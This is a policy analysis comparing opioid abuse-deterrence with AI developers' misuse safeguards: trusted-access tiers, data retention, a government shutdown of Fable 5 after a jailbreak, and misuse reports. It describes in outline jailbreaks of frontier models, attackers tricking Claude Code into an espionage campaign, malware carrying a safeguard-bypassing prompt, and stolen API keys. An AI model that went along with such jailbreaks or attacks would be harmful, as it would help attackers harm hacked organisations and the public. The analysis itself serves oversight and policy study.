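OpenAI takes a similar approach with more levels. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) describes three. Ordinary users got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals for tasks such as analyzing malware or checking that a patch works, but they still could not get help with stealing passwords, deploying malware or attacking other people's systems. A smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to refuse less rather than to be more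 skilled.

The program is now called Daybreak and has two tiers above ordinary access. The table below, based on OpenAI's help page, shows how the main models respond to cybersecurity requests.

| Model | Ordinary user | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organization also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
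| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

OpenAI has required more vetting as its models have improved. A security researcher approved for Blue gets fewer refusals from GPT-5.6 Sol but not from GPT-6.2 Astra. Individuals generally cannot apply for Red, which particularly disadvantages independent researchers.

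### How OpenAI checks its users

Applicants to Daybreak may have to describe their organization, its security skills and the work they want to do. OpenAI considers their identity, the risk, the intended use and how much they could contribute to broader security. A paid contract does not guarantee approval. Individuals must be at least 18, and OpenAI's checks include identity verification and hardware security keys, according to its troubleshooting page.

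Approved organizations may use this access only for internal work on systems they own or have permission to test, and may not resell it or build it into products for customers. The reduced safeguards are off by default, so an administrator must enable them for particular people or projects. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also verifies the organization's security setup and accepts requests only from approved internet addresses.

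Much of this protects the account rather than testing the user's intentions. That is sensible, because anyone who steals a vetted user's login also bypasses the vetting. In June 2026 OpenAI began requiring individuals with the most permissive access to use stronger login protection. Organizations could instead attest that their own login system resisted phishing. The fentanyl program had shown that attestation can be a weak safeguard when nobody checks it.

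OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access to GPT-Rosalind, a separate family of models for biology. Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing papers and planning experiments, while Research covers frontier biology and includes the strongest model. OpenAI verifies the organization, reviews its intended use, and requires an owner or administrator to accept the terms before anyone can start. Approval for one laboratory does not extend to the rest of its university, so a university email address is not enough. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users, even though Discovery users have a weaker model. Institutions that want fewer refusals from OpenAI's general models can apply through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which asks for details of the organization and its proposed uses.

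These programs screen out casual misusers and give OpenAI someone to hold responsible. They are worse at catching a qualified person with a legitimate employer and bad intentions, so OpenAI still monitors approved users and blocks some of their requests.

Google sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, where Anthropic's record-keeping rules apply.

### Keeping records of what users ask

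A classifier that judges one exchange at a time can miss an attack spread over many. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of a user who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access and security tools in another. Each question could be innocent, and the pattern appears only if someone keeps the conversations long enough to compare them.

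Many businesses had *zero data retention* contracts, under which Anthropic kept none of their data. From June 9, 2026, Anthropic required these businesses to accept 30 days of storage if they wanted to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Consumers saw no change because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* limits how the company uses the records. Automated systems look for signs of misuse, and by default no employee can read a conversation. If the systems flag something, one of a small group of approved reviewers may look at it. Anthropic logs every such review, and the reviewers cannot alter the log. Anthropic deletes the records after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. It also promised not to train models on them.

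Anthropic predicted that its data retention rule would be unpopular and could harm its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks" in a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Banks, healthcare providers and law firms were unable to adopt the models, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Some had practical reasons unrelated to distrust of Anthropic. A company that lets a new supplier store its data may have to notify all its customers and change its contracts. Regulated firms also have strict rules about who may read legally privileged documents or reports on drug safety.

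On August 19 OpenAI announced an alternative called Private Safety Processing, which it was testing with early customers. The customer keeps the data on its own systems, or OpenAI stores it under encryption keys that the customer controls. OpenAI receives only a narrow safety signal, without the prompts or answers behind it.

Anthropic followed on September 1 with a system designed with more than 100 customers. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a business can store the records in its own cloud account. Anthropic's automated monitoring examines a moving window of those records for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen logins. It sends any warning to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic does not charge for the system, but the customer pays its cloud provider for the storage.

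How well warning the customer works depends on who is misusing the model. A bank whose employee's login has been stolen has good reason to act on a warning, and knows better than Anthropic what that employee normally does. But a warning sent only to the customer may achieve little if the customer is the attacker, or would rather not find out that one of its employees is. Drug regulators had a similar problem when they left manufacturers to assess their own safety programs.

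The transition also left a gap, because Anthropic planned to phase in the new system during the fall and let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until it was ready. Anthropic thus waived the retention requirement for some customers only weeks after calling it essential. The same exception later covered Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's strongest hacking model, for some customers in the Cyber Verification Program, who use it with reduced safeguards. Anthropic has vetted these customers, which makes misuse less likely, but vetting cannot show what someone later does with a stolen login.

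There is also little evidence that keeping records for 30 days prevents harm. Anthropic says it has seen substantial attempted misuse in recent months, including sophisticated cyberattacks, but does not say in its announcement how many of these cases were discovered only because it had kept the data.

### Weakening a model before publishing it

Monitoring and vetting both require the developer to run the model, so the Chinese company Moonshot, which publishes its models for anyone to download, had to act before release. In October 2026 it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had reduced the model's hacking ability by removing cyberattack material from its training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33 percent.

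Moonshot's cut removed about a sixth of the gain from one model to the next. The score rose by 48 points, when it would have risen by 57.5 without the cut. Moonshot still released a model that was far better at hacking than its last one.

One likely reason for the modest effect is that, according to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot built the new model on the same base as Kimi K3 and changed mainly the later training. Removing material from that later stage would not erase what the base model had learned. Hacking skill also overlaps with programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve. Maier praised the company for being frank about how it had measured and reduced the hacking ability, but noted that its account was a launch post rather than a technical report. He also noted that nobody outside the company could check the figures until Moonshot published the weights, which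 it promised to do by November 4.

Removing an ability has an advantage over refusal training, because a jailbreak cannot unlock what a model never learned. But everyone loses the ability, including defenders who would have used it to protect their own systems. Someone who downloads the model may also be able to train the ability back in.

Moonshot had good reason to try something other than refusals. UK and US government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to TechInformed. AISI warned that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", The Decoder reported.

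Open models can also undermine the terms that other developers set. Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best answers of Anthropic's Fable, a practice known as distillation. If a competitor can copy a restricted model's skills this way and release the copy openly, vetting and monitoring the original model's users will do less to prevent misuse. Anthropic therefore treats distillation as a safety problem as well as a commercial one. It blocks suspected attempts, and with Fable 5.1 it began closing off a common distillation technique, which somewhat inconvenienced a small number of customers with custom software.

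### Requests and orders from the government

The limited release of GPT-5.6 was formally voluntary. In June 2026, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to offer the model only to a small group of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

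OpenAI began the preview on June 26 with about 20 companies. It said it had told the government which companies were taking part, while Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them. OpenAI had expected to stagger the release, but not to need approval for each customer. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* noted that the criteria for approval were unclear.

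OpenAI used the preview of GPT-5.6 Sol to see whether its safeguards let legitimate users finish their work. When a classifier flagged a possible serious violation, the system could pause the answer while a larger model reviewed the whole conversation. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) warned users to expect some delays and mistaken refusals. It also objected to government approval becoming the normal way to release a model, because this "keeps the best tools from users", including people who defend computer networks. OpenAI has since opened the model to ordinary users with standard safeguards.

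In June, President Trump signed an executive order calling only for a voluntary system, in which companies could give the government up to 30 days' early access to powerful models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its limits as voluntary too. But two weeks before the preview, the government had used legally binding export controls to force Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. OpenAI therefore had good reason to think that if it refused a request, the government might issue an order.

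When the controls ended, Anthropic made further voluntary commitments to give government testers early access to its most important new models and their safeguards, and to tell officials about significant jailbreaks. The government also helped develop Anthropic's biology access program. European law requires some measures, such as an invisible watermark on text from new Claude models, which helps people identify AI-written text but does not stop an attacker from using the model.

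Developers chose to adopt the classifiers, user checks and data retention themselves, so they can quickly adjust any that turn out to be badly designed, as Anthropic did with its biology filter. They can also relax these measures under commercial pressure, and no regulator has to agree that the replacements work as well.

### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic made its imperfect misuse filters stricter than necessary and released the model. At the end of November, it instead paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters improve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), presented the company's voluntary measures as first steps toward laws he wants, including required risk assessments and independent testing.

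The pause keeps new models from every ordinary customer, including the great majority who would never misuse them. It does not affect models already on sale, so Fable 5.2 remains available with safeguards Anthropic knows are imperfect. Development also continues, because Amodei considers halting it "both infeasible and undesirable".

Amodei argues that when one company adopts a responsible practice, employees and customers push its competitors to follow. If he is right, a voluntary pause is worth more than its direct effect on one company's models. The dispute over data retention only partly supports this. OpenAI did adopt monitoring across conversations, but its version let customers keep their data private, which gave an alternative to customers who disliked Anthropic's stricter condition. Anthropic relaxed its own rule less than two weeks later.

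## What happened when AI safeguards failed after release?

Developers expected some misuse to get past their safeguards, and planned to catch it through monitoring and then fix the weakness. With Claude Fable 5, the US government intervened first. Anthropic shut the model down for every user three days after its June 2026 release, because of an export control order prompted by a jailbreak that had caused no known harm. Most of the misuse developers have confirmed involved less capable models, and the public knows about it largely because developers chose to report it.

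### The shutdown of Fable 5

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department imposes export controls; Anthropic takes both models offline |
| June 14 | Anthropic's technical staff are in Washington for talks |
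| June 16 | The talks end without agreement |
| June 26 | The government lets a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was stress-testing Fable 5 when its researchers got the model to give information that could help in a cyberattack. Amazon told Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, the government then learned of the jailbreak when Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that other companies' models worried him too.

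On June 12 the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and the rule covered even its own foreign employees. By 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

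The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that Amodei had declined a White House request to patch or withdraw Fable 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). A source close to Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the government had never mentioned a national security threat before the 90-minute deadline. Both accounts could be true if the request first came that Friday.

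### The government's reasons

Anthropic describes the model underlying Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards kept the public from using those abilities, so a report that someone had bypassed them deserved to be taken seriously. Officials could also restore access to a model later, but could not undo a cyberattack on a bank. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within a few weeks.

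Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. In testimony reported by S&P Global (2026), he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does such assessments. He declined to confirm or deny that Jassy had raised the matter.

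The jailbreak only partly explains the order. The controls applied only to foreigners, although an American criminal could have used the jailbreak just as easily. They also covered Mythos 5, which was meant to have fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners. Officials had separate worries about those partners. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 trusted organizations to receive the earlier Mythos model, then added about 50 more. The administration suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked.

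### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic objected that night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government's letter gave no details of the national security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The company had seen a demonstration in which the model identified a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were grounds for recalling any company's model, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

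On June 30 Anthropic published test results to support this. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws described in Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. By this measure, the jailbreak gave users no capability they couldn't get from other models, and it had unlocked only probably harmless requests that the classifiers blocked as a safety margin.

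This is a good argument about the flaws in Amazon's report, but those flaws were easy, so they don't show how the same technique would perform on harder ones. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models. The comparison also covered only Amazon's findings, and CNAS wrote that officials had heard of jailbreaks by researchers at several other companies. AISI had announced its own jailbreak on the day of the release, and some early coverage took that jailbreak to be the cause of the order. AISI's jailbreak was more worrying than Amazon's because it sometimes worked on multi-step tasks, but the government acted only after hearing from Amazon.

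These public statements came without Amazon's report or the government's risk assessment, and the other companies' findings remained unclear, so it is hard to judge whether a shutdown was proportionate. The public information favors Anthropic on the narrow question of Amazon's technique. Anthropic also says that CAISI researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI, which Kessler named as the source of the department's risk assessments, thought well of the safeguards that the order treated as inadequate.

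### A recall without a procedure

The FDA took almost five years from the first report of harm to ask for Opana ER's removal, while the Commerce Department acted the day after Jassy's call. The department could move so fast partly because Anthropic ran the model on computers it controlled, and partly because the order needed very little process. Kessler told the committee that such a letter, unlike a license application, does not require review by other departments.

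Cutting off access so quickly caused problems. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. Tom Tugendhat, a British member of parliament, complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost it overnight, some in the middle of research. The European Commission objected that such measures should not discriminate against partners.

The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) explains that the order stretched laws on transferring sensitive technology to cover simply using a model. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Members of Congress questioned the order in a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026).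 At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to single companies.

Anthropic does not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but it wants a process set out in law, with facts that both sides can examine. CNAS made a similar proposal, in which a standing team at CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce a reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, and match the response to the danger. Anthropic did roughly this kind of cross-model testing with Amazon's technique during the two weeks after the shutdown. A standing team might have done it before anyone decided to withdraw the model.

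### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic closed one known gap by training a new classifier, with the government's help, that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases.

The company also made commitments to the government, beyond the early access to models and safeguards it had promised to testers:

- Its own technical staff will work beside government evaluators during testing.
- Officials will receive its new safeguards to test independently, and its misuse reports before publication.
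- It will set up dedicated teams and provide computing power for joint security research.
- It will help develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Most of these commitments have no deadline. For example, Anthropic promises to notify officials "quickly" of significant jailbreaks but doesn't say within how many hours or days. It also announced a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock, and said it would begin work on a fix immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe kind.

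Bove (2026) observed in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the two models' return largely restored the situation from before the order, with both going to the same kinds of users as before. A more practical gain was a public program for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it much more open than Anthropic's earlier programs because anyone can take part without a confidentiality agreement and can publish after agreeing on the timing. But it pays nothing and does not cover biological or chemical weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic opened up on cyber misuse because it faced outside pressure there.

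### An espionage campaign run through Claude

The Fable 5 case involved researchers looking for weaknesses, but nine months earlier Anthropic had found attackers using Claude Code against real targets. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how a group that Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state tricked Claude Code into attacking about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, while the model did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work.

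The sustained pace of the activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days the company traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them, warned victims and contacted the authorities. It disclosed the campaign publicly on November 13, but did not say how long it had run before detection, which is the figure most needed to judge the monitoring. The company responded reasonably fast after detection, but too late for the organizations whose data the group had already taken.

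The model sometimes produced fake passwords or labeled public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results. A day after publishing its account of the attack, Anthropic corrected "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

### What later reports found

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI and Google publish similar reports. The table gives some of the better-documented cases from Anthropic and OpenAI.

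| Case | How the developer found it | How long it ran | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: a French-speaking activist hacking European political groups | Not stated | A month, on stolen access keys | Disrupted |
| Claude: data thieves linked to the ShinyHunters group | Not stated | About three weeks on one stolen key; total not stated | Accounts banned; victims and authorities contacted |
| Claude: Russian propaganda for radio in the Central African Republic | Tip from outside investigators | Not stated | Account removed; new automated detection |
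| ChatGPT: scams run from Cambodia | Lead from WhatsApp | Not stated | Accounts banned; information shared with other companies and authorities |
| ChatGPT: two China-linked influence campaigns | Not stated | Not stated | Accounts banned |

Two of the five investigations began with an outside tip. This is by design, since Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists partners and public sources alongside the company's own detection tools. So keeping records of what users ask, which Anthropic began requiring for its strongest models in June, is only part of how developers catch misuse.

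Several of the attackers used stolen API keys, the codes that give a customer's software access to a model and identify which customer to charge. To the developer, an attack made with a stolen key looks like the owner's activity. The activist in the table mixed requests in with the owners' normal traffic and got into the systems of at least 14 of 42 targets. Another group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It failed to reach the model, but it had already stolen keys from one company that tested AI products.

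Banning an account also doesn't disable what its user has already built. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes a consultant in Mali who used Claude to write a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic believes he worked with the country's intelligence service. The finished system ran on local AI models, so it kept working after the ban.

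Biology cases were harder to judge. Anthropic reported five cases in which its models might have supported work on biological weapons, but everyone involved was a working scientist, and the company did not accuse them of intending harm. One scientist wanted help with a grant application for experiments on the chikungunya virus at a military research institute. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's investigations, told The New York Times that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon.

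Only one case in the September report involved a Fable or Mythos model, and it was an attempt to copy the model's abilities. Stronger safeguards may partly explain this. But the public could use Fable 5 for only about two of the nine months covered, and misusers may have preferred models that were easier to exploit. Anthropic may also have failed to detect some misuse, which the report therefore couldn't include.

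### OpenAI, Google and criminal jailbreaks

OpenAI's cases involved less technical skill. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network that used ChatGPT to write romantic messages, forge documents and invent investment experts. Judging by their own conversations, the scammers may have dealt with hundreds of targets, some of whom lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI could not verify the losses. Some of the scammers may have been trafficking victims themselves. The two influence campaigns in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) drew almost no real audience. Anthropic found that most of the influence campaigns in its report also drew almost no real audience. The main exceptions were campaigns that could broadcast through state media.

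Google can detect more attacks than its competitors because it also owns Mandiant, a company that investigates computer break-ins. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that criminals were planning a mass attack using a software flaw unknown to the software's maker. Google was convinced by features of the attack code that an AI model had helped to find and exploit the flaw, though probably not its own Gemini. Google alerted the maker and may have stopped the attack before it began. The developer of the model the criminals used may never have known about the misuse.

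There is less evidence on how often criminals rely on jailbreaks, because much harmful work consists of ordinary-looking requests, such as translating a message or debugging a program. Google Threat Intelligence Group found state-linked hackers trying to jailbreak Gemini to look for flaws in routers and other devices. It also examined Android malware that sent requests to Gemini from a victim's phone, using a built-in prompt designed to get past the safeguards. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind the malware. OpenAI (2025) reported in October that it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to develop password-stealing software, and linked them to Russian-speaking criminals through posts on Telegram.

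Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram, the Nigerian armed group, trains its members to jailbreak models for help with explosives and attack planning. They do not say whether the jailbroken models gave the group anything it could not have found elsewhere.

These reports cannot show how common misuse is. Anthropic says it picked its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, and can see only what happens on Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that attackers may use several companies' models for different stages of one operation, so each developer may see only a harmless-looking part. Researchers who track opioid abuse can at least divide cases by the number of patients or residents, but AI developers publish neither a full count of cases nor a common measure of use. More reports from one company may therefore mean more misuse, better detection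 or greater openness.

### Grok's image scandal

The safeguard failure that drew the widest response from regulators began around the end of December 2025. Users of the social network X started asking Grok, the AI model made by X's parent company xAI, to edit photographs of women so that they appeared undressed or barely clothed. Grok often did so in public replies, without a jailbreak, and some of the pictures were of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days.

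On January 9, 2026, X limited image editing through Grok's public replies to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could misuse the feature but did not stop subscribers from doing so. Indonesia and Malaysia then temporarily blocked Grok. Within a week, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. By the end of the month, the British regulator Ofcom, California's attorney general and the European Commission had opened investigations.

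Ofcom and the Commission relied on laws about harmful content on online platforms, not on rules written for AI models. They had clear grounds to act because the images appeared in public on a large social network. A hacker's private conversation with a model leaves no public evidence, so regulators would usually depend on the developer to report it.

### Who must report what

Laws that require such reports are new, and most of them cover only severe harm.

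| Rules | Status in December 2026 | What developers report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; due to take effect January 1, 2027 | Critical safety incidents | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
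| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, whose rules for these models the EU can enforce since August 2026 | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary | No required incident reports | Not applicable | None |

SB 53's definition of a reportable incident matters more than its reporting deadlines. The law covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which generally means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also covers some cases of stolen or uncontrolled models that injure people, and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 harmed nobody, so Anthropic would probably not have had to report it. The espionage campaign probably would not have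 qualified either, unless the losses were enormous.

The European rules cover more incidents. Under the Code, a developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. A successful attack on a hospital could therefore require a report in Europe even if it fell far below California's threshold. A jailbreak that testers find before anyone uses it to cause harm would generally not count as a serious incident in either place.

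The federal executive order of June 2, 2026, deals mainly with the period before release. Developers can voluntarily give the government early access and work with officials to choose trusted partners. The order also sets up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has agreed to join it. According to Axios, Sacks had made sure the order avoided a licensing system. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department required licenses for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

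At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary system. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model that did not follow the order's process, according to S&P Global. That threat may encourage developers to share models before release, but it could discourage them from reporting jailbreaks found afterward, because a company that voluntarily reports one now has reason to fear losing its product within hours. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a similar problem with lawsuits, in which a written record of a known weakness could help prove that the developer was negligent.

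## Where does the comparison between drugs and AI models break down?

After release, an opioid tablet is harder to control than an AI model that its developer hosts, but easier to control than one anyone can download. A regulator who treated every AI model like a tablet would be too strict with hosted models and too lenient with downloadable ones.

| | Opioid tablet | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
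|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing it | Takes months or years; people keep what they have | Takes hours | Impossible |
| Repairing the safeguard | Needs a new tablet | One update reaches every user | Old copies stay as they are |
| Recording use | Prescriptions, but not abuse | Every request, if the developer keeps records | Nothing |
| Reusing a way around the safeguard | Takes work for each tablet | Free until the developer patches it | Free for good |

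### Recall and repair

Companies find it hard to recall medicines they have sold, whereas Anthropic turned off Fable 5 for everyone within a few hours. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine for strep throat that contained a poison used in antifreeze. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI models, recounts that the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to collect it. More than 100 people had died by the time they recovered the last of it.

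This counts in favor of releasing hosted models, because a mistake need not last long. But it helps only if the developer notices the misuse. Logs make that easier because every request passes through the developer's computers, while a drug company never sees what happens to a tablet after it leaves the pharmacy. Even so, an activist using stolen access keys hacked political groups through Claude for a month. Turning off a model also does nothing about what people have already obtained from it.

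Test results can go out of date sooner for an AI model than for a drug. An approved tablet keeps the same formula, so a study of it stays relevant for years. A developer can easily repair or tighten a hosted model's safeguards at any time, but can also loosen them. Even if the model doesn't change, users can write software around it that makes it more capable than it was in testing. *Certified Safe* therefore proposes regular retesting after release, with further tests when a developer retrains a model to fix a weakness.

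### Copied jailbreaks

People share methods for defeating abuse-deterrent tablets by word of mouth, but someone who wants to snort them still has to defeat each tablet separately, and each use uses up a pill. With a jailbreak, one skilled person can do the work and thousands of others can copy the result without understanding it.

Suppose that 1,000 people each have a one-in-1,000 chance of beating a safeguard on their own. If they cannot share their methods, about one of them will succeed on average. If the first to succeed shares a method that works for everyone, all 1,000 get through whenever at least one of them finds it. The chance of that is

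1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63,

so the expected number who get through rises from 1 to about 630. This is the worst case. Many attackers keep their jailbreaks to themselves, and a developer can patch one that becomes public. But it means that a low success rate per person is much less reassuring for a model than for a tablet.

### Who gets hurt

The person who misuses an opioid usually runs the greatest physical risk, though the misuse also harms families and neighbors. People who misuse a model mostly harm others who never agreed to the risk, such as the owners of a hacked network, the targets of a scam or the women in pictures edited with Grok. Misusers also have little reason to stop for their own safety. The FDA could end the clozapine program partly because doctors and patients both want to avoid an infection, but a hacker and a hospital share no such interest.

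On the other hand, potential victims can sometimes use the same technology to protect themselves. A company can use a model to look for flaws in its software before an attacker does, and Amodei counts AI systems among the best tools for defending against malicious uses of AI. An opioid painkiller doesn't protect people from its misuse by others. The benefit is greatest in cybersecurity, where a defender can sometimes install a patch within hours, and smaller in biology, where a vaccine takes far longer to develop and deliver.

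Harm from an AI model can also come all at once. Opioid deaths happen one at a time, so researchers could count them, compare states and eventually work out the new OxyContin's effects. A biological weapon could kill thousands of people before any surveillance system recorded a trend. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns against treating the lack of catastrophic misuse of open-weight models as evidence that they are safe. Developers and governments may learn that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone has misused it.

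That warning applies less to scams, propaganda and ordinary hacking, where harm adds up case by case, much as it does with opioids. Monitoring after release could work reasonably well for these if developers published comparable figures. It is of little use for mass-casualty weapons, because the number of incidents stays at zero until the disaster, so most of the protection has to be in place before release.

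### Products that last months

According to *Certified Safe*, FDA reviewers have six to ten months to decide on a new drug, and the agency then looks at incoming safety data every six to twelve months. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, then Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 by the end of November. Purdue finished its required studies of the new OxyContin nine years after approval, and a study of an AI model that took that long would describe a model hardly anyone still used.

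AI developers get some of their data much sooner. Researchers needed about six months to see the fall in OxyContin abuse among people entering treatment, while a developer can see within days which requests its classifiers block. Successive models also share many safeguards, so what a developer learns from one can help with the next. But blocked requests measure attempts and false positives. Harm to victims takes longer to discover, and by then the developer may be selling a more capable model to the same misusers. On balance, the pace of development makes it riskier to release a model first and study its misuse later.

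### Open weights cannot be taken back

Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Once a developer has published the files, people can copy and share them indefinitely. Attackers can train away the safeguards, and other users can weaken them by accident when they adapt a model for a new purpose. Standard tests often miss that change. License terms are also hard to enforce. For example, people allegedly used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which the license forbade.

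Anyone who downloads a published model can keep using it and make more copies. Drugs have no real equivalent, because a bad batch of tablets eventually runs out or expires, and making more requires a factory.

The availability of open-weight models also limits what restrictions on hosted models can achieve. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models were five to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. If the gap is still about that size, vetting the users of a hosted model mainly delays access to abilities that will later be freely available. That delay can help if defenders use it to fix their systems.

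The case for open models is still strong. Most governments, universities and startups will never be able to build a frontier model, and many cannot afford to depend on closed ones. An article in Just Security argues that ending open-weight development in the United States might not slow China down and would push these users toward Chinese models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) adds that a mix of open and closed models helps defensive tools spread.

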